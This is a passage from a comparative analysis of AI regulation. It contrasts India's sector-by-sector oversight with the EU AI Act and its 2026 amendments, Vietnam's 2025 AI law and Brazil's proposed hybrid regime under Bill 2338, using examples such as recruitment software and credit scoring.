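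In health care, the main AI text comes from the Indian Council of Medical Research, which funds and guides medical research. Its 2023 ethical guidelines cover both research and patient care, and call for bias assessments, independent ethical review, good data, human control and a clear division of responsibility between developers and clinicians. They are more specific to medicine than anything in the national Guidelines, but they are advisory. The Council does not license hospitals, and a clinic faces no penalty under the guidelines if it buys diagnostic software without checking whether it works on its patients.

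The binding rules for such software come from device law. Since 2020 India's Medical Devices Rules have covered software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), which regulates medicines and devices, shares enforcement with the states. It sorts devices into four risk classes, and manufacturers and importers generally need a licence for all but the simplest. Selling a device without a required licence can lead to prison. These duties apply to the provider, whereas those set by the RBI, SEBI and TRAI apply to firms that use AI. In October 2025 the CDSCO published draft guidance on how the rules apply to medical software.

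If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the software's maker may need a licence. But device law may not apply at all when the hospital summarises patients' notes with a general-purpose model that its developer did not intend for diagnosis. In that case, the hospital has only the Council's advice and general laws, such as data protection law, to follow.

### Coverage by sector

In the table, "none listed" means Omkar's overview of Indian regulators names no AI-specific rule for the field. The overview dates from February 2026 and covers national bodies, so it could miss later rules or state rules. This matters most for policing, which the constitution assigns to the states, and for schooling, where the states share responsibility with the national government.

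| Sector | AI-specific text | Status, December 2026 | General rules that also apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and lending | RBI guidance on model risk (December 2026) | Issued; advisory | RBI Directions |
| Securities | SEBI rule on responsibility for AI tools (2025) | In force and binding; fuller guidelines in preparation | Conduct rules for brokers and advisers |
| Telecoms | TRAI guidelines (October 2026) | Draft | Licence conditions |
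| Insurance | None listed | Absent | Information and cyber security guidelines |
| Health care and research | Medical research council's ethical guidelines (2023) | Issued; advisory | Consumer and data protection law |
| Medical devices | Guidance on medical software (October 2025) | Published in draft | Medical Devices Rules |
| Hiring | None listed | Absent | Statutes on wages, disability, transgender people and caste atrocities |
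| Schooling | None listed | Absent | Data protection law |
| Policing | None listed | Absent | Criminal procedure and evidence law |

SEBI's short rule is the only AI-specific text in the table that binds firms and is in force. The others are advice or drafts.

The record on speed is mixed. Supporters of sectoral oversight expect existing regulators to move faster than a legislature, and SEBI did. The RBI took 28 months to get from its first draft on credit models to final guidance, during which it widened the subject from credit to every model a bank uses. The guidance still comes a year before the EU's duties for credit scoring, but those will be binding and the guidance is not. MeitY produced its binding labelling rules much faster. In India, speed seems to have depended less on whether a rule was sectoral than on whether the regulator already had a power it could use and whether it was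 content with a narrow rule.

The RBI's draft is comparable in depth to a horizontal law, and it shows that a sector regulator can write serious AI rules. It covers models that drift as data change, providers that alter a model after a bank has tested it, invented answers from generative AI, and staff who tire of checking a machine's output and start approving everything. But the more detailed rules have less legal force. SEBI's rule is binding but only a few lines long, and the RBI's long draft has no penalty.

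Coverage is most uneven outside finance and telecoms. Banks, brokers and phone companies need permission to operate from a specialised regulator, which can attach conditions. Employers need no such permission to hire, so no sector regulator is responsible for recruitment software. Schools and police forces answer mostly to governments, which may themselves be buying the AI.

Coverage can differ between sectors even for the same product. The Reserve Bank of India's draft covers models that a bank uses for "business or any other operations", which on a plain reading includes software that ranks job applicants. Under the draft, a bank should test such software independently and keep it in an inventory. TRAI's draft covers AI in networks and services, so a phone company's recruitment software would probably fall outside it. A supermarket chain that buys the same software faces no AI-specific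 rule in the table, though the same people may apply for jobs there.

### Whether general rules fill the empty rows

A defender of the Indian approach would object that an empty row does not mean an absence of law, since a regulator that already forbids certain conduct need not forbid it again for AI. For example, India's 2023 consumer protection guidelines on dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into buying or agreeing to something, ban showing a shopper a cheap item and then switching to a more expensive one. Omkar describes how AI could tailor that trick to each shopper. The guidelines still apply in that case, so an extra AI rule would add little.

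This objection is strong where the wrong is visible in the result and does not depend on the method used, but weaker where people can find the harm only by testing the system. A rejected job applicant sees one rejection. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to learn that software marks down women who have taken career breaks, and a general ban on discrimination, where it applies at all, does not require an employer to make that comparison before using the software. The RBI and TRAI texts add testing before use, monitoring afterwards and record-keeping, which the general rules in the bottom three rows mostly lack.

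The regulators' own behaviour also counts against the objection. The RBI already had guidance on credit risk models, and its Directions applied to banks whatever technology they used. TRAI could already act against operators under their licences. Both still decided that AI needed its own text. The RBI cited wider use of AI and reliance on outside suppliers, and TRAI cited biased results, changes in model behaviour and deliberate attacks. This evidence is not conclusive, because regulators may have an interest in expanding their remit. But these two know their general rules well, and if they found them insufficient for banks and phone networks, it is hard to see why the general rules for schools and police forces would be enough.

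However, AI-specific texts do not always protect people better than general rules. The Medical Devices Rules treat AI like other software, but the maker of a diagnostic tool may need a licence before selling it. The maker of a credit score needs no licence from the RBI, and a bank that uses the score without testing it would only be ignoring advice.

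## The case for one law across sectors, as the European Union makes it

An Indian supermarket chain can buy software that ranks job applicants without having to follow any AI-specific rules, because no sector regulator oversees hiring. In the European Union, both the buyer and the maker of the same software will have binding duties from 2 December 2027. The EU has no hiring regulator either, but its AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, alongside credit, schooling and policing.

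### The argument for a common floor

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, did not initially favour binding rules on AI. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, the Commission changed its position because an expert group had found gaps in existing law, civil society organisations wanted mandatory duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a draft Act in April 2021.

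The main argument for a horizontal law is that AI tends to fail in the same ways across sectors. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Any of these can harm a patient as well as a borrower. If one law requires companies to deal with them, people get the same minimum protection in every listed field, and sector regulators can add to it. The nearly identical risk criteria in the RBI's and TRAI's drafts support this argument.

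A horizontal law can also put duties directly on providers. Under the RBI's draft, a provider that refuses to give a bank test documents risks only losing a customer. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare the documents whether or not a customer asks, and an authority can fine it if it does not. This helps small deployers most, such as schools, which lack the expertise to test a product and the bargaining power to demand its records.

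Common definitions save work for a company that sells to both banks and hospitals. They are especially valuable in the EU, which adopted the Act under its power to build a single market and would otherwise risk 27 national AI laws. India already has one national market, so it would gain less from them.

Supporters also argue that with one law, nobody has to wait for each regulator to act, but the EU's law has been slow to take effect. Its high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission published the draft. Every sector in the EU has had to wait for the same law and the same technical standards, whereas in India a regulator that is ready can move ahead of the others, as SEBI did in 2025.

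### Banned practices

The Act bans a short list of practices outright, and most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that:

- manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in a way likely to cause significant harm;
- scores people on their social behaviour, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
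- predicts whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone;
- builds a facial recognition database by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- uses biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. They need a national law that allows it and authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

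A general rule can cover employers that no sector regulator oversees, which sector rules cannot easily do. The ban on inferring emotions at work, for example, applies to every employer, from banks to call centres and warehouses.

### The high-risk list

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in the Act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

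Many of these uses are by the state, which India's sector regulators mostly do not oversee. The list includes software that decides who qualifies for public benefits, judges the reliability of evidence or helps examine asylum claims.

The list also creates gaps of its own. It includes AI that prices life and health insurance for individuals, but not motor insurance. It covers credit scoring but not fraud detection, so software that wrongly freezes a customer's account may escape the strict duties. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new Act, but adding a use outside them requires amending the Act.

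Providers classify their own systems. They may decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must document this decision and register the system, and they cannot use the exception if the system profiles people, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these decisions by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation in May. In one of the Commission's published examples, a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies cannot use the exception because its recommendations directly affect who is referred to employers.

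### A recruitment tool before and after sale

Suppose a software company wants to sell the supermarket chain its ranking tool after the high-risk duties begin.

1. **Design.** The company sets up a process for managing risks throughout the tool's life. It checks its training data for errors and bias, makes the tool keep automatic logs, and designs it so that a person can understand and override the ranking. It also has to meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.
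2. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks the tool against these requirements, signs a declaration that it complies and registers it in an EU database. It can do this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.
3. **Use.** The supermarket follows the instructions, assigns trained staff to oversee the tool and keeps its logs. It tells workers' representatives before introducing the tool, and tells applicants that it is using it.
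4. **Monitoring.** The company keeps collecting information on how the tool performs. It must report serious incidents to an authority, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count.
5. **Redress.** A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in the decision. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority, under a provision quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

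Public bodies, and banks that score individuals' credit, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duties to inform and explain give loan applicants rights that the RBI's draft lacks.

Step 2 is less strict than it sounds, because no outsider has to check systems for hiring, credit and public benefits before they go on sale. The Act relies on the provider's judgement, much as TRAI's draft relies on an operator's own officer. The two differ in what authorities can do later. Under the Act, they can demand the provider's documents and training data and, if these are not enough, the source code. They can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk duties, and up to €35 million or 7% for a banned practice. For larger companies, the limit is the higher figure in each pair.

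The law also covers companies that turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If the supermarket adapts a general office assistant to rank applicants, it becomes the provider, with all the duties that brings. The assistant's maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Makers therefore have a reason to exclude such uses in their terms, which would leave the supermarket to prove compliance without their help.

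The Act's requirements are general. For example, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not give a number. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows their official standards is presumed to comply. Without the standards, each company has to work out for itself what is enough.

### Duties that apply at every level of risk

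Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These rules overlap with MeitY's labelling rules in India, but those apply mainly to platforms rather than to the companies that make or use the generator. Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models.

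### Sector regulators still do much of the enforcing

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, a type of body that originally checked the safety of goods on sale. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives much of this work to existing regulators. Financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, and product authorities oversee AI in the products they already inspect. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, countries must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Countries can choose other authorities for finance and products if they ensure coordination.

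Which authority supervises an AI system depends on what the system is used for. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring model, but whichever authority handles employment oversees its recruitment tool, because hiring is not directly connected with a financial service. The RBI's draft would cover both models. A bank in the EU may therefore deal with more AI supervisors than a bank in India, but a supermarket in the EU also has an AI supervisor.

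Two EU bodies coordinate the system. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models and some of the rules on AI systems. The AI Board, which has one representative from each member country, advises the Commission and national authorities so that they interpret the law in the same way. The Board cannot fine companies or overrule a national authority. Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can get a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority.

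The EU is therefore closer to a hybrid regime than is usually assumed. Like India, it relies on banking supervisors to check banks' credit models, but the EU's supervisors will enforce binding duties from the AI Act.

### The 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before most of it applied. In June and July 2026, legislators adopted the changes, which took effect on 27 July. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister who spoke for the member countries' governments, called them a step "towards a more competitive European Union" in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

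The largest change was the delay, which moved duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to many countries being late in setting up their authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were ready, with a final deadline. Legislators insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

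The delay matters more because of an exemption for older systems. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a competing tool launched a month later would have to comply. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. In the private sector, the common minimum rules will therefore apply mainly to new products at first.

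Legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, it has barred companies from selling AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The maker of an image generator with weak filters can therefore break the law without ever advertising this use. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

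The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law therefore covers a schoolboy who fakes a picture of a classmate, while the AI Act covers the company that supplied the app. This division makes sense because one order against a provider can stop far more images than prosecuting one user. The ban took effect only about nine months after the Council and Parliament first took it up in March. This horizontal law proved fairly quick to amend when legislators agreed on the harm, although O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had worried that such a law would become outdated.

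The amendments also widened the AI Office's role. It now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a recruitment assistant that a model developer builds on its own model and sells, while a national authority supervises a similar assistant that a startup builds on that model.

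The Office's remit excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that police, border agencies or financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it resists an investigation or ignores an order. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

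Other changes eased the burden on companies. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. Machinery moved almost entirely to its own sector law. But the law firm Cooley notes that legislators refused to drop the requirement that providers register systems they have exempted from the high-risk list. Without registration, authorities would have no easy way to find providers that had wrongly exempted their systems.

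### What applies in December 2026

| Duties | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | In force |
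| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

The last two rows list the duties that most distinguish the EU's approach from India's. No provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment for a hiring or credit tool under the Act, and no financial supervisor has enforced the high-risk duties against a bank. The cost of compliance is therefore unknown, as is whether self-assessment will catch biased systems. The rules in force mainly cover banned uses, generated content and general-purpose models.

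### Vietnam's version

Vietnam adopted a law with a similar structure while the EU was still preparing to apply its own. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025 and it took effect on 1 March 2026, making Vietnam one of the first countries in Southeast Asia with a standalone AI law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Vietnam's AI law now in force*. Another law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, says many of the law's concepts come from the EU.

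The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting a medium- or high-risk system into service. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment. The ministry leads enforcement, other ministries set detailed requirements for their own sectors, and provincial governments supervise locally. The ministry will also set up a national fund for AI development, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. Like India's AIGEG, the ministry has to both promote AI and control its risks.

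The law bans harmful deception and the exploitation of vulnerable people, as the EU's does, but it lacks the EU's specific bans on social scoring, inferring workers' emotions and live facial recognition by police. Unlike the EU's law, it bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, which gives the authorities wide discretion over speech.

It is also stricter on compensation. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must generally pay the victim, who does not have to prove who was at fault. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if they agreed on this beforehand. A Vietnamese hospital that buys a foreign system may therefore have to pay for damage from a defect it could not have found, unless it negotiated such an agreement.

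The largest difference is what counts as high-risk. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) took effect on 15 August 2026 and lists 46 systems, none of them for hiring. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in court proceedings. Twenty-five of the transport entries concern aircraft or airports, including separate entries for refuelling and assigning boarding gates.

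There has been little enforcement so far, and implementation began slowly. A government decree of 30 April set out many of the procedures, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting urgent incidents. But Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported that, as of 5 June, the online portal for notifying the ministry had still not launched and the government had announced no formal alternative. For at least three months, providers therefore had a legal duty to notify the ministry but no official way to do so.

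High-risk systems that were already operating have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. If neither side changes its dates, Vietnam will apply its version of the EU's high-risk duties before the EU does.

### Whether a copied law fits

The AI Act depends on many institutions outside the Act, including standards bodies, accredited testers and experienced product inspectors. A government can copy the text in a year but may need much longer to build these institutions. The EU's own delay is strong evidence for this objection. Some of the world's richest countries could not get standards and authorities ready in two years, and a poorer country with fewer specialists will probably struggle more. Vietnam's missing portal would have been much simpler to provide than a working system of conformity assessment. The paperwork could also be a heavy burden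 for small firms that adapt foreign models, like the Kenyan startups Ngugi describes.

Vietnamese officials reply that having no law was also harmful. In Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, Tran Van Son of the Ministry of Science and Technology calls the law inevitable, and the newspaper adds that companies and researchers lacked a stable legal basis for investing in AI. The minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, called it "an urgent requirement" in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025). The ministry's *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025) says it also wanted a law in line with international practice. These are the views of people who promoted the law, and they do not show that it has increased investment.

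Vietnam's government will help startups and small firms with the cost of the law's conformity assessments and give them free templates. A data protection assessment can also replace the risk dossier. The government's decree accepts equivalent international technical documentation, so a company may be able to reuse papers prepared for the EU. Copying the EU's concepts can therefore reduce paperwork for companies that sell in both markets, which a wholly original law might not.

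But Vietnam made the law easier to apply partly by narrowing it. Credit scoring is high-risk only if the system makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves it, and the loan is above a threshold set by the central bank. In the EU, scoring an individual's credit is enough to make a system high-risk. So a Vietnamese bank can avoid the high-risk duties by having an officer approve each decision, even if the officer almost always follows the score, a habit that the RBI's draft warns against. A job applicant in Hanoi, like one in Mumbai, is not protected by high-risk rules when software ranks applications, although Vietnam's prime minister could add hiring to the high-risk list without a new law.

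## The case for one law enforced by existing regulators, as Brazil proposes

A Brazilian supermarket that uses AI to rank job applicants has no industry regulator, and neither does one in India. Under Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would oversee the supermarket, while a bank, a hospital or a phone company would answer to its existing regulator. The bill would set the basic duties for all four. Brazil's Senate chose this hybrid regime to cover as many fields as the EU does without creating a new agency.

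### Why the Senate gave up a central authority

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill after a committee of jurists had worked on the subject for a year. Under an early plan, one central authority would have enforced it. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes how senators dropped that plan in mid-2024 in favour of existing regulators, such as Anatel for telecoms, Anvisa for medicines and medical devices, Anac for aviation and the Central Bank. Businesses in several industries had pressed for the change because they did not want a new state agency with so much power.

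Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, argues that a "super agency" would be unworkable because people use AI for such different things, from monitoring dams to reading clinical tests and managing motorway traffic. One authority would lack the knowledge and budget to regulate them all, and companies would need to capture only one regulator.

Palma overstates this a little. The ANPD already supervises personal data in hospitals, banks and shops, so one authority can apply a general duty in many fields. Palma's argument is stronger for technical duties, such as deciding how accurate a diagnostic tool must be. The point about capture also applies to sector regulators, whose closeness to their industries Palma counts as an advantage. Palma wrote the opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the jurists' draft and supports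 the bill.

### Who would do what

The bill would link the regulators in a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, known as the SIA. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, in *Complementação de voto*, set out its structure in the text that went to the Senate committee in December 2024:

- **General rules.** The ANPD coordinates the system and writes rules that bind every sector. They cover what organisations must publish about their use of AI, how they assess its impact and how they report serious incidents. It has to write them in collaboration with the other members.
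- **Sector rules.** Each regulator writes specific rules for its field, lists the uses there that count as high-risk, inspects companies and punishes violations. It can also relax or waive some duties.
- **Residual competence.** The ANPD has full power to make rules, inspect and punish in economic activities that have no sector regulator.
- **Advice.** A council for regulatory cooperation, called CRIA, and a committee of scientists and other experts advise the system. Neither has power over companies.

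Suppose a company sells software that helps doctors read scans. It would assess the software's impact using the ANPD's general method and send the result to Anvisa, which could add requirements specific to radiology. If the software began to miss tumours, the company would report this to Anvisa, which could order it to fix the problem. If the company also sold a recruitment tool to supermarkets, it would deal with the ANPD at every step for that tool.

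Under the bill, a company that discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights once its system is on the market or in use must tell its sector regulator immediately. It must also report serious incidents, such as threats to life or major damage to property, but only after the regulator has set a deadline and defined what makes an incident serious. If Anvisa took three years to do so, health companies would not have this second duty until then, even if telecoms companies were already reporting serious incidents to Anatel.

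The residual power is also limited to "economic activities", which clearly include a supermarket but probably not a state police force or a public school. The ANPD could ask a public body for details of its AI and issue a technical opinion, and public bodies could face warnings or suspension of a system. But although the text lists several police uses as high-risk, it does not clearly give any one authority full supervision of AI in policing.

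### When the regulators disagree

Under the Senate committee's text, no member of the SIA ranks above another. The sector regulator's position prevails on technical questions within a regulated market, while the ANPD's rules on general questions bind everyone. This works only if the regulators agree on which questions are general, and the text is sometimes unclear. For example, one paragraph makes the ANPD responsible for setting how often companies must update their impact assessments, and the next gives sector regulators the same task.

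The ANPD and other regulators can sign agreements on how to divide the work and can investigate companies jointly, but the bill names nobody to decide if they cannot agree. Palma would add a shared calendar of planned rules, joint decisions on matters that concern several regulators, and a formal procedure for settling conflicts. These additions would require changes to the bill and to Brazil's general law on regulatory agencies. Palma would still not put the ANPD in charge of the others, because in this model it is a generalist that should take up specific questions only in exceptional cases. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) also devoted a chapter of about twenty pages to the SIA in the changes it proposed to the Chamber of Deputies, so even the bill's allies considered this part unfinished.

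### The President's second bill

In December 2025, a year after the Senate approved its bill, the President sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA. CGI.br, the steering committee that advises on Brazil's internet policy, explains that the government wanted to avoid a "vício de iniciativa", a constitutional defect that arises when the wrong person introduces a bill. Under Brazil's constitution, only the President can introduce bills that create bodies in the federal executive. Because a senator introduced Bill 2338, a court might strike down the chapter that sets up the SIA and gives the ANPD its new role.

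Congress included articles creating the ANPD in the 2018 data protection law, but President Michel Temer vetoed them for the same reason and then established the authority by provisional measure.

Marques Junior (2025), of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, reproduces the second bill with the ministers' reasons for it. They argue that the executive should propose how to organise itself for the work that Bill 2338 would give it. But their bill, number 6237/2025, also changes who holds power:

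| Question | Senate committee text (2024) | President's bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | ANPD, as coordinator | A council (CBIA) of up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD |
| Who writes general rules? | ANPD, in collaboration with the other members | ANPD, after consulting the members, whose advice does not bind it |
| Who writes sector rules? | Sector regulators | Sector regulators, following the guidelines of the CBIA and ANPD |
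| Who holds residual competence? | ANPD, for economic activities | ANPD, for economic and social activities |
| Who can audit high-risk systems? | ANPD | Sector regulators in their fields; ANPD elsewhere |
| Who settles conflicts? | Nobody named; ANPD can sign agreements with regulators | Nobody named; agreements, plus CBIA guidelines on coordination |

The ministers' council is the largest change. It would approve strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators must implement, and could require them to consider whether a new use is high-risk. Like India's AIGEG, it would put ministers in charge of coordination and give sector regulators no seat, although it would have to consult them. Ministers could set national priorities that no regulator has the authority to set. But the council would also be responsible for promoting AI, so regulators might receive guidelines from people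 with a strong interest in expanding its use.

Adding "social activities" to the residual power is an improvement, because it would probably cover some schools and welfare services that the Senate's wording leaves out. But the President's list narrows protection by omitting a criterion in the Senate text that lets regulators class a use as high-risk because it threatens reliable public information, free expression or democracy. Gomes had kept this criterion despite attempts to delete it.

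The second bill contains no bans, no rights for affected people and no fines, so passing it alone would give regulators new powers but few duties to enforce. Bill 2338 would create those duties, but if Congress passed only that bill, a court might strike down the system for enforcing them. Brazil's hybrid therefore needs both bills, or a single bill that combines them and has the President's agreement.

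### Banned uses, high-risk uses and rights

Like the EU's law, the Senate committee's text bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others. The bans cover:

- systems that induce people to harm themselves or others, or exploit their vulnerabilities to do so;
- systems that assess someone's traits or past behaviour to predict crime;
- systems that help to create or spread child sexual abuse material;
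- social scoring by the state, if it is illegitimate or disproportionate;
- autonomous weapons, although the bill does not apply to systems used only for national defence;
- live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions.

The bill's exceptions for live facial recognition are wider than the EU's. Police could use it to find missing people, catch people in the act of crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants and, with a judge's approval, investigate crimes. Since police always have warrants outstanding, the exception for warrants could justify scanning crowds on most days. But the bill also requires each use to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and much would depend on how the courts apply that test.

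The high-risk list has twelve entries, including recruitment and dismissal, student selection, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control. It also includes some systems that predict offences by profiling people, which seems to conflict with the ban on predicting crime. A system is not high-risk if it does not influence the decision or performs only a narrow procedural task.

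A company must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before putting it on the market, keep the assessment up to date and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. But the company doesn't have to determine whether a system is high-risk in the first place. Gomes reports that this step was originally mandatory and became a "good practice" to encourage economic freedom. Unlike an EU provider, which has to document and register an exemption, a Brazilian company could skip this classification, and a regulator would have to find the system and reclassify it.

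Brazil's proposal would give everyone the right to know when they are interacting with AI, to privacy, and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could contest its decision, demand an explanation of it, and ask for a person to review it. Companies could limit an explanation to protect trade secrets, and replace human oversight with other measures if they showed that such oversight was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

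The bill would also require judges to shift the burden of proof to the company if the way the system works made the victim's case excessively hard to prove. India's rule for securities firms gives investors no such help.

Regulators could suspend a system or fine a violator up to 50 million reais. For a company, the fine could be up to 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil, but the drafting does not make clear whether the 50 million reais limit would still apply. Palma warns that Brazilian regulators detect few violations, collect very little of the fines they impose, and often negotiate settlements in which companies invest money instead of paying fines. Both bills would let regulators make similar agreements about AI.

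### Objections from industry and civil society

The final committee text had unusually broad support. When Gomes presented it on 5 December 2024, he named the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and the Coalition for Digital Rights among its backers, according to Zanatta and Rielli. Banks and hospitals would keep their existing regulators, and rights groups would get a law with bans and enforceable rights. Giving enforcement to a central agency instead would probably have lost the text some of its business support.

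Another industry group, the Minas Gerais state federation FIEMG (2025), says that companies face legal uncertainty because Brazil has no specific framework for AI, and asks for clear rules that promote innovation. This suggests that some businesses would rather have a law than none. Much of the private sector had earlier wanted a law that set out only principles, without duties graded by risk. Zanatta and Rielli, of Data Privacy Brasil, replied that such a law would be ineffective against the most dangerous uses.

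Two senators argued that the ANPD's residual power created overlaps and gave one authority too much power, and a third wanted to delete the article on it. Gomes answered that the power filled a gap, and reworded the text to stress that the ANPD would act only where no sector regulator existed. In principle, this answers the worry about overlaps. Without the power, nobody would supervise the supermarket's recruitment tool under the new law. But the text still grants the power twice in almost identical words, so the senators had a point about the drafting.

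Other amendments tried to change how the bill defines high-risk uses. Companies can plan more easily if regulators cannot add to the list of these uses, and Gomes accepted that regulators needed less discretion. He required them to give reasons for additions, hear from the affected industries and allow a transition period. But he still let them add to the list, because a fixed one would become outdated and unfairly favor companies whose equally risky systems were not on it. Sector regulators would also have to set different criteria for startups and small firms, which partly addresses the worry about cost.

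Businesses also wanted three seats in the SIA for their confederations. Gomes refused because the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups. The President's bill offers a compromise, an advisory committee for business and civil society. The committee has the same initials, CRIA, as the Senate's council of regulators.

Civil society's main complaint was that senators weakened the bill to win this support. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Gomes removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments, which would have given workers a say before an employer introduced a system. He also rejected amendments to guarantee human review when a system disciplines or dismisses workers, saying that the bill offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy further. The bill keeps a general right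 to human review of high-risk decisions and lists dismissal as high-risk, so workers lost less than the rejected amendments suggest.

Systems used by internet platforms also came off the high-risk list. Gomes said the entry was too vague and could endanger freedom of expression. The vagueness was a fair objection, but narrower wording could have fixed it. Recommendation algorithms affect more people than most of the uses still on the list, and regulators would now have to add them through a separate procedure. Data Privacy Brasil also opposed the exceptions for live facial recognition throughout 2024, but it welcomed the final text and urged Congress to pass it, evidently because it thought an imperfect law was better than none.

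### Where the bill stands

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 under an urgent procedure, after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). It has been in the Chamber of Deputies since. The rapporteur there, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was due to deliver his report on 19 May 2026, with a vote planned eight days later, but neither happened. TozziniFreire blames the delay on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

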